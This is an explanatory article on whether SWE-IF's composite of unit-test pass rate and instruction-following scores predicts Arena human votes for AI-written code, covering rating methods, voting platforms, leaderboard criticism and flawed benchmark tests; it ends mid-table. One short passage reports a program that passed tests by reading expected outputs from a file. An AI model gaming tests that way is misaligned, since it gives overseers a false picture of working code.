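# Do combined automated scores predict human preference for AI-written code better than any single score?

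## Two ways of ranking models that write code

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write a computer program from a request in ordinary English. The people who build and use these models rank them in two ways. For automatic ranking, each model writes code to solve a set of programming problems, and a computer runs the code and counts how many programs produce the correct output. Human ranking uses votes from people who compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer.

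The two rankings may not match. Votes come from the people the code is meant to serve, but they are slow to gather, and a new model has none. Automatic scores take little effort to compute, and anyone can reproduce them. Researchers have therefore tried to combine several automatic scores into one that tracks human votes more closely than any of them does alone. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a prominent attempt for code in *SWE-IF*, which they first posted in October 2025 as "Vibe Checker" and later published at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

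### One request, two answers

Zhong and colleagues open with a small example. A user asks for a function, `fib(n)`, that returns the n-th Fibonacci number (in the series 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it). The user adds a condition: the function must use a `for` loop. One answer works by calling itself to get the two earlier numbers, which programmers call recursion. The other walks along the series in a loop. The paper prints both in abbreviated form; in full they might read:

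```python
# Answer 1: recursion
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n-1) + fib(n-2)

# Answer 2: loop
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

A unit test is a small automatic check that a piece of code gives the right result for a particular input. The documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing tool, calls this a test case. For this request, a tester might write three: `fib(0)` must return 0, `fib(1)` must return 1, and `fib(10)` must return 55. Both answers pass all three, but only the second does what the user asked.

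Tests could distinguish the two answers only indirectly, by their speed. For `fib(50)`, the loop takes fifty steps and the recursion makes about forty billion calls, so a test on that input with a time limit would fail the recursive answer. A fast recursive version would still pass.

### Scores that a computer can give

Before testing became the usual way to grade a model's code, most evaluations compared the text of an answer with that of a reference solution. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued that text matching cannot account for the huge number of different programs that do the same job. The two Fibonacci functions, for example, have little in common beyond their first line. Chen and colleagues added that human developers already judge code by testing it, since adding new code to a project usually depends on its passing unit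 tests. Their problem set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

The pass rate (Func for short, also written pass@1) is the share of problems for which a model's first answer passes every test. The term has another meaning in work on training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define a "test-case pass rate" as the share of tests that one answer passes. An answer that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9 on that measure but does not count toward pass@1.

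The instruction-following score, or IF, covers the condition about the loop. Zhong and colleagues take existing programming problems and add instructions that software can check, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the number of branches in a function. For each instruction, a small program called the verifier returns pass or fail. IF is the share of these instructions that a model's answers follow. On the Fibonacci request, the recursive answer gets full marks for function and zero for instructions, while the loop gets full marks for both. A loop that returned the wrong number would get zero for function and full marks for instructions, so neither score can replace the other on a single answer. A composite can improve on the separate scores only if they also rank models differently when averaged over a thousand problems, which these examples don't show.

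Both scores come from static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer scores without human votes. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say such benchmarks are popular partly because of their low cost and reproducibility. They also note that the questions are not open-ended, so they miss much of how people use a model, and that a fixed set can leak into the training data of later models, whose high scores may then reflect memory more than skill.

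### A vote between two answers

Chiang and colleagues built the best-known alternative, a public website now called Arena (originally Chatbot Arena, then LMArena). A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them or clicks "tie" or "both are bad", and can continue the conversation before deciding. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. A statistical model then turns the votes into one number for each model, its arena rating. The designers asked visitors to choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten because they thought it too hard to hold many different users to one grading standard.

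A model's rating combines votes that people cast for different reasons, and the votes don't record those reasons. Someone who asked for a loop may reject the recursive Fibonacci function because it ignores the request. Another person may prefer it anyway because it looks like the definition in a mathematics textbook. A third may run both functions, get 55 from each, and click "tie".

Voters also judge different things on different platforms. *Copilot Arena* runs inside a programmer's code editor, offers two suggestions for the code in progress and asks which one the programmer prefers. On Code Arena, a newer platform, models build whole web applications, and Arena asks people to compare the running results for functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste. A person trying out a finished application may never look at the code. "Human preference" for code therefore always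 means the preference of a particular group of people judging a particular thing. Zhong and colleagues use ratings from the coding section of LMArena's text leaderboard.

### Merging the scores

A composite is one score made from two or more others, usually as a weighted sum. The idea is much older than language models. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that compare countries, cites a 2006 review by Bandura that listed more than 160 such indices. According to the handbook, supporters think a single summary figure can capture something real and gets attention, while opponents would leave the indicators separate, mainly because they regard the weights as arbitrary.

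Composites are common in AI evaluation too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives coding a quarter of the weight in its general index of model intelligence, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its separate index for coding agents, which its *Coding Agent Index 方法论* ("methodology") sets out, is the plain average of three benchmarks. Equal shares of this kind owe nothing to human votes. Zhong and colleagues go about it differently. Their composite is

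α·IF + (1−α)·Func,

where α, a number from 0 to 1, is the share given to instruction following, and they look for the α at which the composite agrees best with arena ratings.

Invented figures for four models show how a mixture could beat both of its parts:

| Model | Func | IF | Composite at α = 0.5 | Place by human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 90 | 70 | 1 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 80 | 60 | 3 |
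| D | 45 | 60 | 52.5 | 4 |

Four models make six pairs. Func orders four of the pairs as the voters do, but puts B above A and D above C. IF matches the voters on every pair except B and C. The composite matches them on all six, and would do so with any α between one third and two thirds.

A correlation expresses this kind of agreement as one number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when models that rank high on one scale also rank high on the other, around 0 when a model's position on one scale doesn't help predict its position on the other, and close to −1 when one order is roughly the reverse of the other. Some correlation measures use only the order of the models, as the count of pairs does, while others also use the size of the gaps between them.

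### What the claim requires

Zhong and colleagues write in their abstract that the composite "correlates best with human preference". In their conclusion they make the stronger claim that it "predicts human preference substantially better than either metric alone". For the stronger claim to hold, the composite must correlate more strongly with arena ratings than the best single automatic score does, across a set of models whose ratings were not used to choose the composite's weights.

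A combined score must be compared with the best single score because pass rate, the usual choice, may predict human preference poorly. If a combined score easily beats pass rate but only equals the instruction-following score (IF), measuring instruction following alone would give the same improvement.

The composite has to be tested on fresh models because its formula includes each single score as a special case. At α = 0 it equals Func, and at α = 1 it equals IF. A search over every α from 0 to 1 therefore can't do worse than the better single score on the models used in the search. If any value in between fits even slightly better, the composite beats both single scores. That could happen because people care about both qualities, or because the scores of a few models happened to favor that value.

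The composite's advantage can disappear when a fifth invented model is added. Model E has a Func of 68 and an IF of 64, and voters put it last. With α fixed at 0.5, the weight that ranked the first four models perfectly, the composite gives E a score of 66 and ranks it second, above B, C and D. The composite now gets seven of the ten pairs right, while IF alone gets eight. One model proves little, and a different one could have favoured the composite. Testing whether the composite predicts votes better than IF alone requires models that were not used to choose α.

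### Ranking models and picking answers

The claim is a model-level one, with one point per model on each scale. The item-level question is whether, given two answers to the same request, the one a person would choose gets the higher score. Researchers in machine translation call these two levels system-level and segment-level correlation, as *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) explains. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), on language models that judge other models' answers, likewise reports agreement with human votes separately for verdicts and for systems.

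A score that is good at picking the better of two answers can still be bad at ranking models, and the reverse is also possible. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) explain in *JuStRank* that a ranking depends on how a score's errors fall across models as well as on how many there are. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60 comparisons out of 100. One automatic score matches the human choice only 60% of the time, and it is equally likely to be wrong whichever model people preferred. It will pick A in about 36 of the 60 comparisons that A won and 16 of the 40 that A lost, for a total of 52. Over many thousands of comparisons, that small lead is enough to rank A first, correctly, although the score is a poor guide to any one answer. Another score matches the human choice 85% of the time, but all 15 of its errors are in B's favour. It picks A in only 45 comparisons, so it ranks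 B first, incorrectly.

SWE-IF can compare automatic scores with human preference only at the level of whole models. Its scores come from answers to benchmark problems, while its ratings come from votes on answers to prompts that visitors typed into LMArena, so no individual answer has both a score and a vote.

A company picking a coding assistant wants to know which one its programmers will like over months of use. A score that reliably ranked models in the order people would put them in could save the company a long trial. Model developers could also use such a score when deciding which version to release. LMArena says that its users' preferences have already changed how models are trained and which ones get released. An automatic score that predicted those preferences would let developers check every candidate version in advance.

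Developers also use automated scores for training, where the item-level question matters more. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a problem, a program gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Li and colleagues describe this procedure, with unit tests supplying the reward, as a standard way to improve models at code. *SWE-IF* argues that such training teaches models an incomplete idea of good code, and offers its verifiers as an additional source of reward. A more conservative survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), advises developers to base rewards on running the code wherever tests exist and to keep preference rewards for secondary goals.

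A reward scores one answer at a time. A developer who adds instruction following to it assumes that, of two working Fibonacci functions, people will usually prefer the one with the loop they asked for. That may well be true, but a composite score could rank thirty models perfectly without anyone having tested that assumption.

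## How human votes become a rating for each model

Each Chatbot Arena vote compares two models' answers to one visitor's request. To compare these votes with benchmark scores, researchers need one number per model. Chiang and colleagues calculate it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The share of votes a model wins would be a poor substitute because it depends on the model's opponents, and the site deliberately pairs models of similar strength.

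### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength, written ξ. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. A tie can count as half a win for each side. Chiang and colleagues also weight the votes so that pairings the site showed often don't outweigh those it showed rarely.

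Arena publishes these strengths on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The conversion multiplies each strength by about 174 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds the same constant to all of them. In terms of the resulting ratings, R, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

If one model leads another by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1 + 0.56 gives 0.64, so the leading model should win about 64% of votes against the other. A 50-point lead means 57%, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%. Arena once used Elo's own method, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game, but switched to fitting the ratings to all the votes at once because that gives better estimates.

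The fit can also compare two models that voters have never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. The fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so it predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. Now suppose voters do compare A and C, and A wins only 60 of 100 votes. No three ratings match all these results. The best compromise shrinks each gap to about 57 points, which understates A's record against B (58% predicted, 64% observed) and overstates its record against C (66% predicted, 60% observed). Results like these can arise when C is good at something A is bad at, such as web pages, a difference that a single rating per model can't represent.

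Ratings also have no absolute level. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of the predictions, so a rating of 1450 doesn't mean that people found the code acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) shows that people can become harder to please without changing their minds about which model is better. It uses 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. In the fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, but over 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

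The same study estimates that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. Yet across the whole platform, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. Ratings, and any automatic score that tracks them, can therefore help rank the models but can't show whether users are satisfied with them.

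### How precise a rating is

A rating is an estimate from a finite number of votes, and the usual way to show its uncertainty is the bootstrap. A computer draws votes at random from those collected, putting each back after drawing it, until the new set is as large as the original. Some votes appear more than once in the new set and others not at all. The computer fits ratings to this set and repeats the procedure a hundred times or more. Each model's error bar is the range that holds the middle 95% of its ratings.

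More votes make the estimated gap between two models more precise. If A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, its lead is 100 points, with a 95% range of roughly 30 to 180. If it wins 6,400 of 10,000, the range narrows to about 93 to 107. Chiang and colleagues tried both the bootstrap and a direct formula to calculate these ranges, and chose the formula because it gave narrower ranges on large samples. LMArena also uses a formula in Arena-Rank, the open-source code behind its leaderboards, partly for speed.

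Arena now turns these ranges into a "rank spread" for each model, which runs from the best rank it could have to the worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose range reaches above the bottom of its own. Two models whose rank spreads overlap count as tied.

A correlation based on rank order counts any reversed pair of models as an error, even when their human ratings are nearly tied. In the September 2025 ratings that Zhong and colleagues use, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 1470 points and GPT-5 has 1467, which means Gemini is expected to win 50.4% of votes between the two. A composite of automatic scores that puts GPT-5 first would still be marked down for that small difference.

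Error bars cover only the random variation in which votes were collected. They don't cover changes in who votes or what people ask, and they can make a first-place ranking look more secure than it is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

### Style control

Voters may reward long, neatly formatted answers whatever their content. In August 2024 the Arena team introduced a correction for this, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They add terms for style to the same regression that produces the ratings. It is easiest to see in terms of odds, meaning the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses:

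ln(odds that A wins) = ξA − ξB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Without the last four terms, this is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one of four features: length in tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write), number of headers, number of bold passages and number of lists. Each γ is the effect of that feature on votes, which the computer estimates together with the strengths.

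The length term is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. It is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Suppose A and B split their votes evenly, A always writes twice as much as B, and the fitted γ for length is 0.6. Length then adds 0.2 to A's log-odds in every battle, or about 35 Elo points, so the fit must rate A about 35 points below B to match the even split. On the real data, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length had by far the largest effect of the four.

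The correction makes a large difference to ratings for code. Zhong and colleagues list the ratings of 30 models on LMArena's coding leaderboard of September 18, 2025, both with and without style control. These are six of them:

| Model | Without style control | With style control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1430 | 1481 | +51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1468 | 1470 | +2 |
| GPT-5 | 1440 | 1467 | +27 |
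| Kimi K2 | 1391 | 1454 | +63 |
| Grok 4 | 1431 | 1440 | +9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1202 | 1287 | +85 |

Claude 4 Opus moves from fifth place among the 30 models to first, overtaking Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 4 falls from fourth to eighth even though its rating rises. All but one of the 30 ratings rise, by 41 points on average. Only differences between ratings matter, so a model that gains less than 41 points falls relative to the average. Relative to that average, Claude 3 Haiku gains 44 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro loses 39.

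It is less clear whether the corrected ratings are closer to what people want. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang warn that their analysis is observational, so if better answers also tend to be longer, the regression may attribute to length a preference that was actually for quality. This could happen with code, because some SWE-IF instructions ask for documentation, and documented code is longer. The regression could then attribute part of a vote for the better-documented answer to length, which would remove that part from the ratings that Zhong and colleagues try to predict. They use the style-controlled ratings, which are LMArena's default, and report that their conclusions also hold without the correction.

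The list of corrections has kept growing. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. In March 2026, Arena began converting a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May, Arena added a term to correct for each bias. The new battles also added longer and harder prompts, more of which involved coding. Arena ratings from 2026 therefore measure something slightly different from those from 2025, and weights that suited the older ratings may not suit the newer ones.

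### Where people vote on code

Most published rankings of code models by human vote come from four platforms. The platforms differ in who votes, what the voters see, and whether anyone runs the code before the vote.

| Platform | Who votes | On what | Is the code run? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, coding subset | Visitors to a public website | Chat answers to coding questions | Not by the site | Over 800,000 votes by September 2025 |
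| Copilot Arena | Programmers at work in their editor | Short completions of their own code | No | 11,604 votes, 10 models |
| BigCodeArena | Open-source community members and recruited volunteers | Whole programs, in conversations of two or more turns | Yes | 4,731 votes, 10 models |
| WebDev Arena, now Code Arena | Visitors to a public website | Web applications | Yes | 10,500 comparisons released from WebDev Arena |

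Chiang and colleagues expected most Chatbot Arena voters to be hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. According to *Copilot Arena*, only 40% of the coding prompts on Chatbot Arena contain any code, and 2.6% ask the model to fill a gap in a program.

Copilot Arena is used largely for filling gaps in code. It shows two suggestions, one above the other, in the editor Visual Studio Code. The programmer votes by pressing Tab to accept the upper one or Shift+Tab to accept the lower, but can also ignore both and keep typing. Half of the votes came within seven seconds, too quickly for much testing. Over three months, 1,642 people voted while working in 103 programming languages. Unlike the Fibonacci user, they mostly didn't write out requests with conditions attached, so the models often had no explicit instruction to follow.

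Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, argue that people can't judge code reliably by reading it. Their platform runs the two competing programs and lets the voter click through the results, type into them and edit the code before choosing. They advertised it in open-source communities and recruited 15 experienced volunteers. Voters could also mark which answer was better on points such as correctness, efficiency or ease of maintenance. Zhuo and colleagues later asked language models to guess the human votes. GPT-4o matched 54.6% of them from the text alone and 63.8% when it also had the results of running the code. That suggests the voters were reacting to what the programs did, though a few of the other models did worse when given the results.

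On WebDev Arena, models built web applications, all with the Next.js framework. Arena now gathers such votes on Code Arena, where it was still adding models to the WebDev leaderboard in late October 2026. In July 2026 it opened a second leaderboard for complete applications, which requires models to plan over many steps and use software tools. Copilot Arena does not appear in the changelog's entries from late April to late October 2026. Arena has also begun to rank models without relying on votes alone. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, scores them on signs of how a working session went, such as whether the user downloaded the files or had to retry. New voting platforms continue to appear for narrower kinds of work. *DSArena* (2026), for example, collects blind votes on complete data-analysis reports, along with voters' reasons.

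Chiang and colleagues checked the crowd's votes by having graduate students judge a sample of the same battles, looking up facts before they chose. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The crowd's mistakes made the models look closer than they were, but didn't change which was ahead. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against Llama 2 13B, a lead of about 250 Elo points, but 89% of one student's votes, a lead of about 370. On BigCodeArena, two experts who reran the code in 470 conversations agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time. The two checks used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show whether running code makes votes more reliable.

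### How far the human rankings agree

Both *Copilot Arena* and Zhuo and colleagues compared their rankings with others, using Spearman correlation, which looks only at the order of the models.

| Ranking | Compared with | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, coding | 0.62 |
| Copilot Arena | Chatbot Arena, all topics | 0.48 |
| Copilot Arena | LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench | −0.15 to 0.10 |
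| BigCodeArena | Chatbot Arena, coding | 0.68 |
| BigCodeArena | WebDev Arena | 0.50 |
| BigCodeArena | BigCodeBench | 0.43 |
| BigCodeArena, plain web pages only | WebDev Arena | 0.68 |

The three benchmarks in the third row are static. In both studies, the new human ranking most closely matched another human ranking. But the human rankings are far from interchangeable, and BigCodeArena agrees with WebDev Arena only slightly better than it does with a static benchmark.

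These correlations are rough because each is based on about ten models. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.62 across ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.10 with one from about −0.6 to 0.7. The data therefore can't show that Copilot Arena agrees better with Chatbot Arena than with the benchmarks. Some of the disagreement must also be noise, since each arena's ratings contain errors.

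Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the rest. When Zhuo and colleagues kept only BigCodeArena's votes on plain web pages, the correlation with WebDev Arena rose from 0.50 to 0.68. *Copilot Arena* found a similar effect in its own votes when it compared each model's win rates on website and server code with its win rates on algorithm problems. Of 90 possible changes, 28 were large, meaning that one model's win rate against another rose by more than about 17 percentage points. Comparing Python with all other languages produced only six large changes. The type of task seems to affect people's preferences between models much more than the programming language does.

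A composite fitted to one arena can match that arena's ranking exactly and still predict another's less well. If a score put the ten Copilot Arena models in the same order as Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard, its correlation with that leaderboard would be 1, but its correlation with Copilot Arena would be 0.62, the correlation between the two rankings. Another score might predict Copilot Arena better, but fitting weights to Chatbot Arena would not identify it. The weight α that Zhong and colleagues look for is therefore fitted to LMArena's coding voters, and the best value for programmers in an editor may be different.

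This matters for SWE-IF because Zhong and colleagues cite the weak and negative correlations on Copilot Arena as a sign that passing tests misses something people care about. They propose that instruction following is what's missing, but they test the idea on LMArena. Their pass rates come from BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench, two of the three benchmarks that failed to match Copilot Arena. Whether adding instruction following would fix the mismatch with Copilot Arena remains untested. It might not, because *Copilot Arena* attributes the mismatch to its more realistic mix of users and tasks, and completing half-written code takes different skills from following a list of style rules.

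### The Leaderboard Illusion

In the best-known criticism of arena ratings, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that a few large developers had advantages on Chatbot Arena that others lacked. These developers could test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. They also found that large developers received far more of the site's data than the makers of open models did, which made it easier to train a model to suit Arena's users. The site also retired many models without announcing it, although a fair Bradley–Terry fit depends on continuing to compare models with each other on similar questions.

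Picking the highest-rated of many test versions inflates the rating even when all the versions are equally good. If a company tests ten identical versions and each rating has a typical error of 5 points, the highest will on average be nearly 8 points too high. That is small compared with the range of ratings on the whole leaderboard, but larger than the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Votes cast after release should reduce this error. Training on Arena's own data could have a larger and more lasting effect, because it would raise a model's rating without necessarily improving its pass rate or instruction following. In a comparison across 30 models, it would then look as if the automatic scores had missed something voters value.

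LMArena said that the paper contained errors, that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing, and that one company's choice to submit more models did not make the process unfair to the others. Its later policy addresses some of the complaints about secrecy. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that the company lists only publicly available models, has logged every change of method since July 2025, and publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes. Outsiders can rerun the calculation on the released votes, but they can't use those votes alone to check how Arena shares the rest among developers.

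## Scoring code by tests passed and instructions obeyed

The two automatic scores, Func and IF, average pass-or-fail results over roughly a thousand problems, so both depend on what the benchmark's builders chose to count as a pass.

### From one answer to pass@k

Func is the simplest case of a measure called pass@k: the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem passes all its tests. A researcher could generate exactly k answers per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues therefore generate a larger number of answers, n, and count the c that pass. For each problem they calculate

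pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, and the fraction is the share of those picks that contain only failures.

Suppose a model writes five versions of `fib(n)` and two of them pass. There are ten ways to pick two of the five, and three of those pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. Pass@1 is 2/5, the share of correct answers. Squaring the failure rate of 0.6 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.64 for pass@2, which is too low because it allows for picking the same failed answer twice.

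The choice of k greatly affects the score. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each. Pass@1 suits a comparison with arena votes because a visitor sees a single answer from each model.

Zhong and colleagues ran four Gemini models five times on the BigCodeBench problems to check how stable the pass rates are. Most of the standard deviations were below 0.35 percentage points, but repeated runs don't show how much a score depends on the choice of problems. With 1,140 problems and a pass rate near 50%, a different set of similar problems would typically move the score by about 1.5 points. That matters because 29 of the 31 models score between 44.4% and 53.1%. GPT-5 scores 46.5%, below the older GPT-4o at 49.8%. On the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 scores 71.5% and GPT-4o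 scores 42.8%.

### When the tests are wrong

Incorrect code can pass tests. The three Fibonacci tests use the inputs 0, 1 and 10, so a function that only stored those three answers would pass. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, describes a program that passed 62 of 133 test cases by reading the expected outputs from a file. The fix was to stop the code under test from reading such files.

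Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI found good evidence of this while building SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems it released in 2024. Each problem is a bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests from the human programmers' fix. OpenAI had engineers screen problems from an older set, SWE-bench, to remove the faulty ones. *Multi-step SWE* reports that the engineers flagged 61.1% of the sampled problems for tests that might reject valid solutions.

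The screening missed many flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that names its function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests check that three are fixed.

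The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the set. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so flaws are probably rarer among the other 362. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 97% by September 2026. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 problems, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Models probably pass some of them from memory, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed".

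A faulty test that every model fails lowers all the scores without changing the ranking, but the ranking changes when one model has memorized the hidden function name and another hasn't. OpenAI's audit doesn't cover BigCodeBench or LiveCodeBench, so nobody can infer from it how many of the problems behind Func are faulty.

### From 800 linter rules to 30 instructions

To build the second score, Zhong and colleagues started from a linter, a program that reads code without running it and flags anything that breaks a rule. Ruff, a linter for Python, has more than 800 rules. They added some instructions about the text around the code, which a linter can't check. They then merged overlapping rules, keeping the broader ones, and dropped those that apply only in niche situations.

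Next came a filter for difficulty. They tried each remaining instruction on Gemini 2.5 Flash with a hard subset of BigCodeBench. If the model obeyed the instruction more than 90% of the time and its pass rate didn't fall, they removed it. They reviewed borderline cases by hand. The 30 instructions that survived form a set called VeriCode, with five categories:

| Category | Instructions | Example |
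|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | Keep every line within a maximum length |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | Limit the number of branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | Describe functions in a named format, such as Google's |
| Error handling | 4 | Use the error name `OSError` instead of its older aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | Handle files with the `pathlib` module |

The filter helps the score distinguish between models, because an instruction that every model obeys reveals no difference between them. But it selects instructions by difficulty, regardless of how much people care about them. If models had already learned the habits that matter most to users, the filter would have removed the instructions that test those habits.

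### One verifier, step by step

The branch limit shows how a verifier works. The prompt tells the model how many branches each function may have, and explains that `if`, `elif` and `else` clauses, `for` loops and a few other constructs all count. Suppose the limit is two, and a model writes this function to add up some numbers while ignoring their minus signs:

```python
def absolute_total(numbers):
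    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n < 0:
            total -= n
        else:
            total += n
    return total
```

The loop, the `if` and the `else` make three branches. The verifier sends the code to Ruff with only the branch rule (PLR0912) switched on and its limit set to 2. Ruff finds a violation, so the verifier returns fail.

The model could have replaced the four lines inside the loop with `total += abs(n)`, which is shorter and clearer, or with `total += -n if n < 0 else n`. The second version makes the same decision as the original code, but both versions pass because Ruff's rule covers only `if` statements, not Python's one-line conditional expressions.

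Ruff checks compliance with 27 of the 30 instructions. One 80-character line fails a 79-character limit, just as fifty would. Several verifiers also check only for violations, so passing them doesn't show that the instruction changed what the model wrote. Code that never mentions an error passes the `OSError` check, and code with naturally short lines passes the length check.

### Five instructions for every problem

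The instructions have to fit the problem, since a rule about files makes no sense for a Fibonacci function. For each problem, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the 30 instructions and had Claude 4 Opus go through them once, keeping each one that was relevant to the request and didn't contradict an instruction already kept. Claude also chose settings, such as a limit of three branches, and the researchers replaced invalid values with defaults. Every model got the same five instructions for a given problem. Two of the researchers checked the choices for 100 problems and found no irrelevant or conflicting instructions.

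This procedure turned the 1,140 practical tasks of BigCodeBench into Big-SWE-IF, and 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench into Live-SWE-IF. Logic instructions make up 35.9% of instructions in Big-SWE-IF and 42.3% in Live-SWE-IF, while library instructions make up only 2.2% and 0.1%. So IF is already a kind of composite, in which each category's weight depends on how often Claude picked it.

Claude 4 Opus, which selected the instructions, also has the highest single-prompt IF score on Big-SWE-IF, so it may have favored instructions that suit it. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as the selector and got a similar mix of instruction categories. That makes a large bias less likely, although the two models could still have picked different instructions within a category.

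The models receive the instructions in two settings. In single-turn generation, one prompt contains the problem and all the instructions. In multi-turn editing, the model first solves the original problem and then receives the instructions one at a time, revising its code after each. The verifiers and unit tests check only the last version.

### Three formulas

For a problem with k instructions, let Iⱼ be 1 if the answer passes the verifier for instruction j, and 0 if it fails. Zhong and colleagues define two scores:

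instruction-level IF = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₖ) / k

task-level IF = 1 if all k instructions pass, and 0 otherwise

An answer that obeys four of its five instructions scores 0.8 at the instruction level and 0 at the task level. The two scores are identical when a prompt has only one instruction. The composite uses prompts of this kind, so its IF is the share of problems on which a model obeyed the instruction.

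A third formula measures how much the instructions damage the code's function. If S₀ is the pass rate on the original problems and Sₖ the pass rate with k instructions added, then

functional regression = (S₀ − Sₖ) / S₀

OpenAI's o4 mini passes 52.28% of Big-SWE-IF problems without instructions. With five instructions in a single prompt, its pass rate drops to about 47.3%, a loss of five percentage points and a regression of 9.56%. Regression is relative to the starting pass rate, so the same five-point loss would be a regression of 20% for a model that started at 25%. Regression does not affect the composite, because Func is the pass rate on the original problems.

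### How 31 models did in 2025

The highest task-level scores with five instructions in a single prompt were 46.75% on Big-SWE-IF, by Claude 4 Opus, and 40.95% on Live-SWE-IF, by GPT-5. Even the best model therefore broke at least one rule on more than half of the problems. The Live-SWE-IF results cover only 24 models, because Zhong and colleagues excluded seven that failed to complete more than a tenth of their answers. These are six of the models on Big-SWE-IF, all with five instructions:

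| Model | Regression, one prompt | Regression, step by step | Task-level IF, one prompt | Task-level IF, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | −2.1% | 3.8% | 46.8% | 42.1% |
| Grok 4 | 1.0% | 4.5% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
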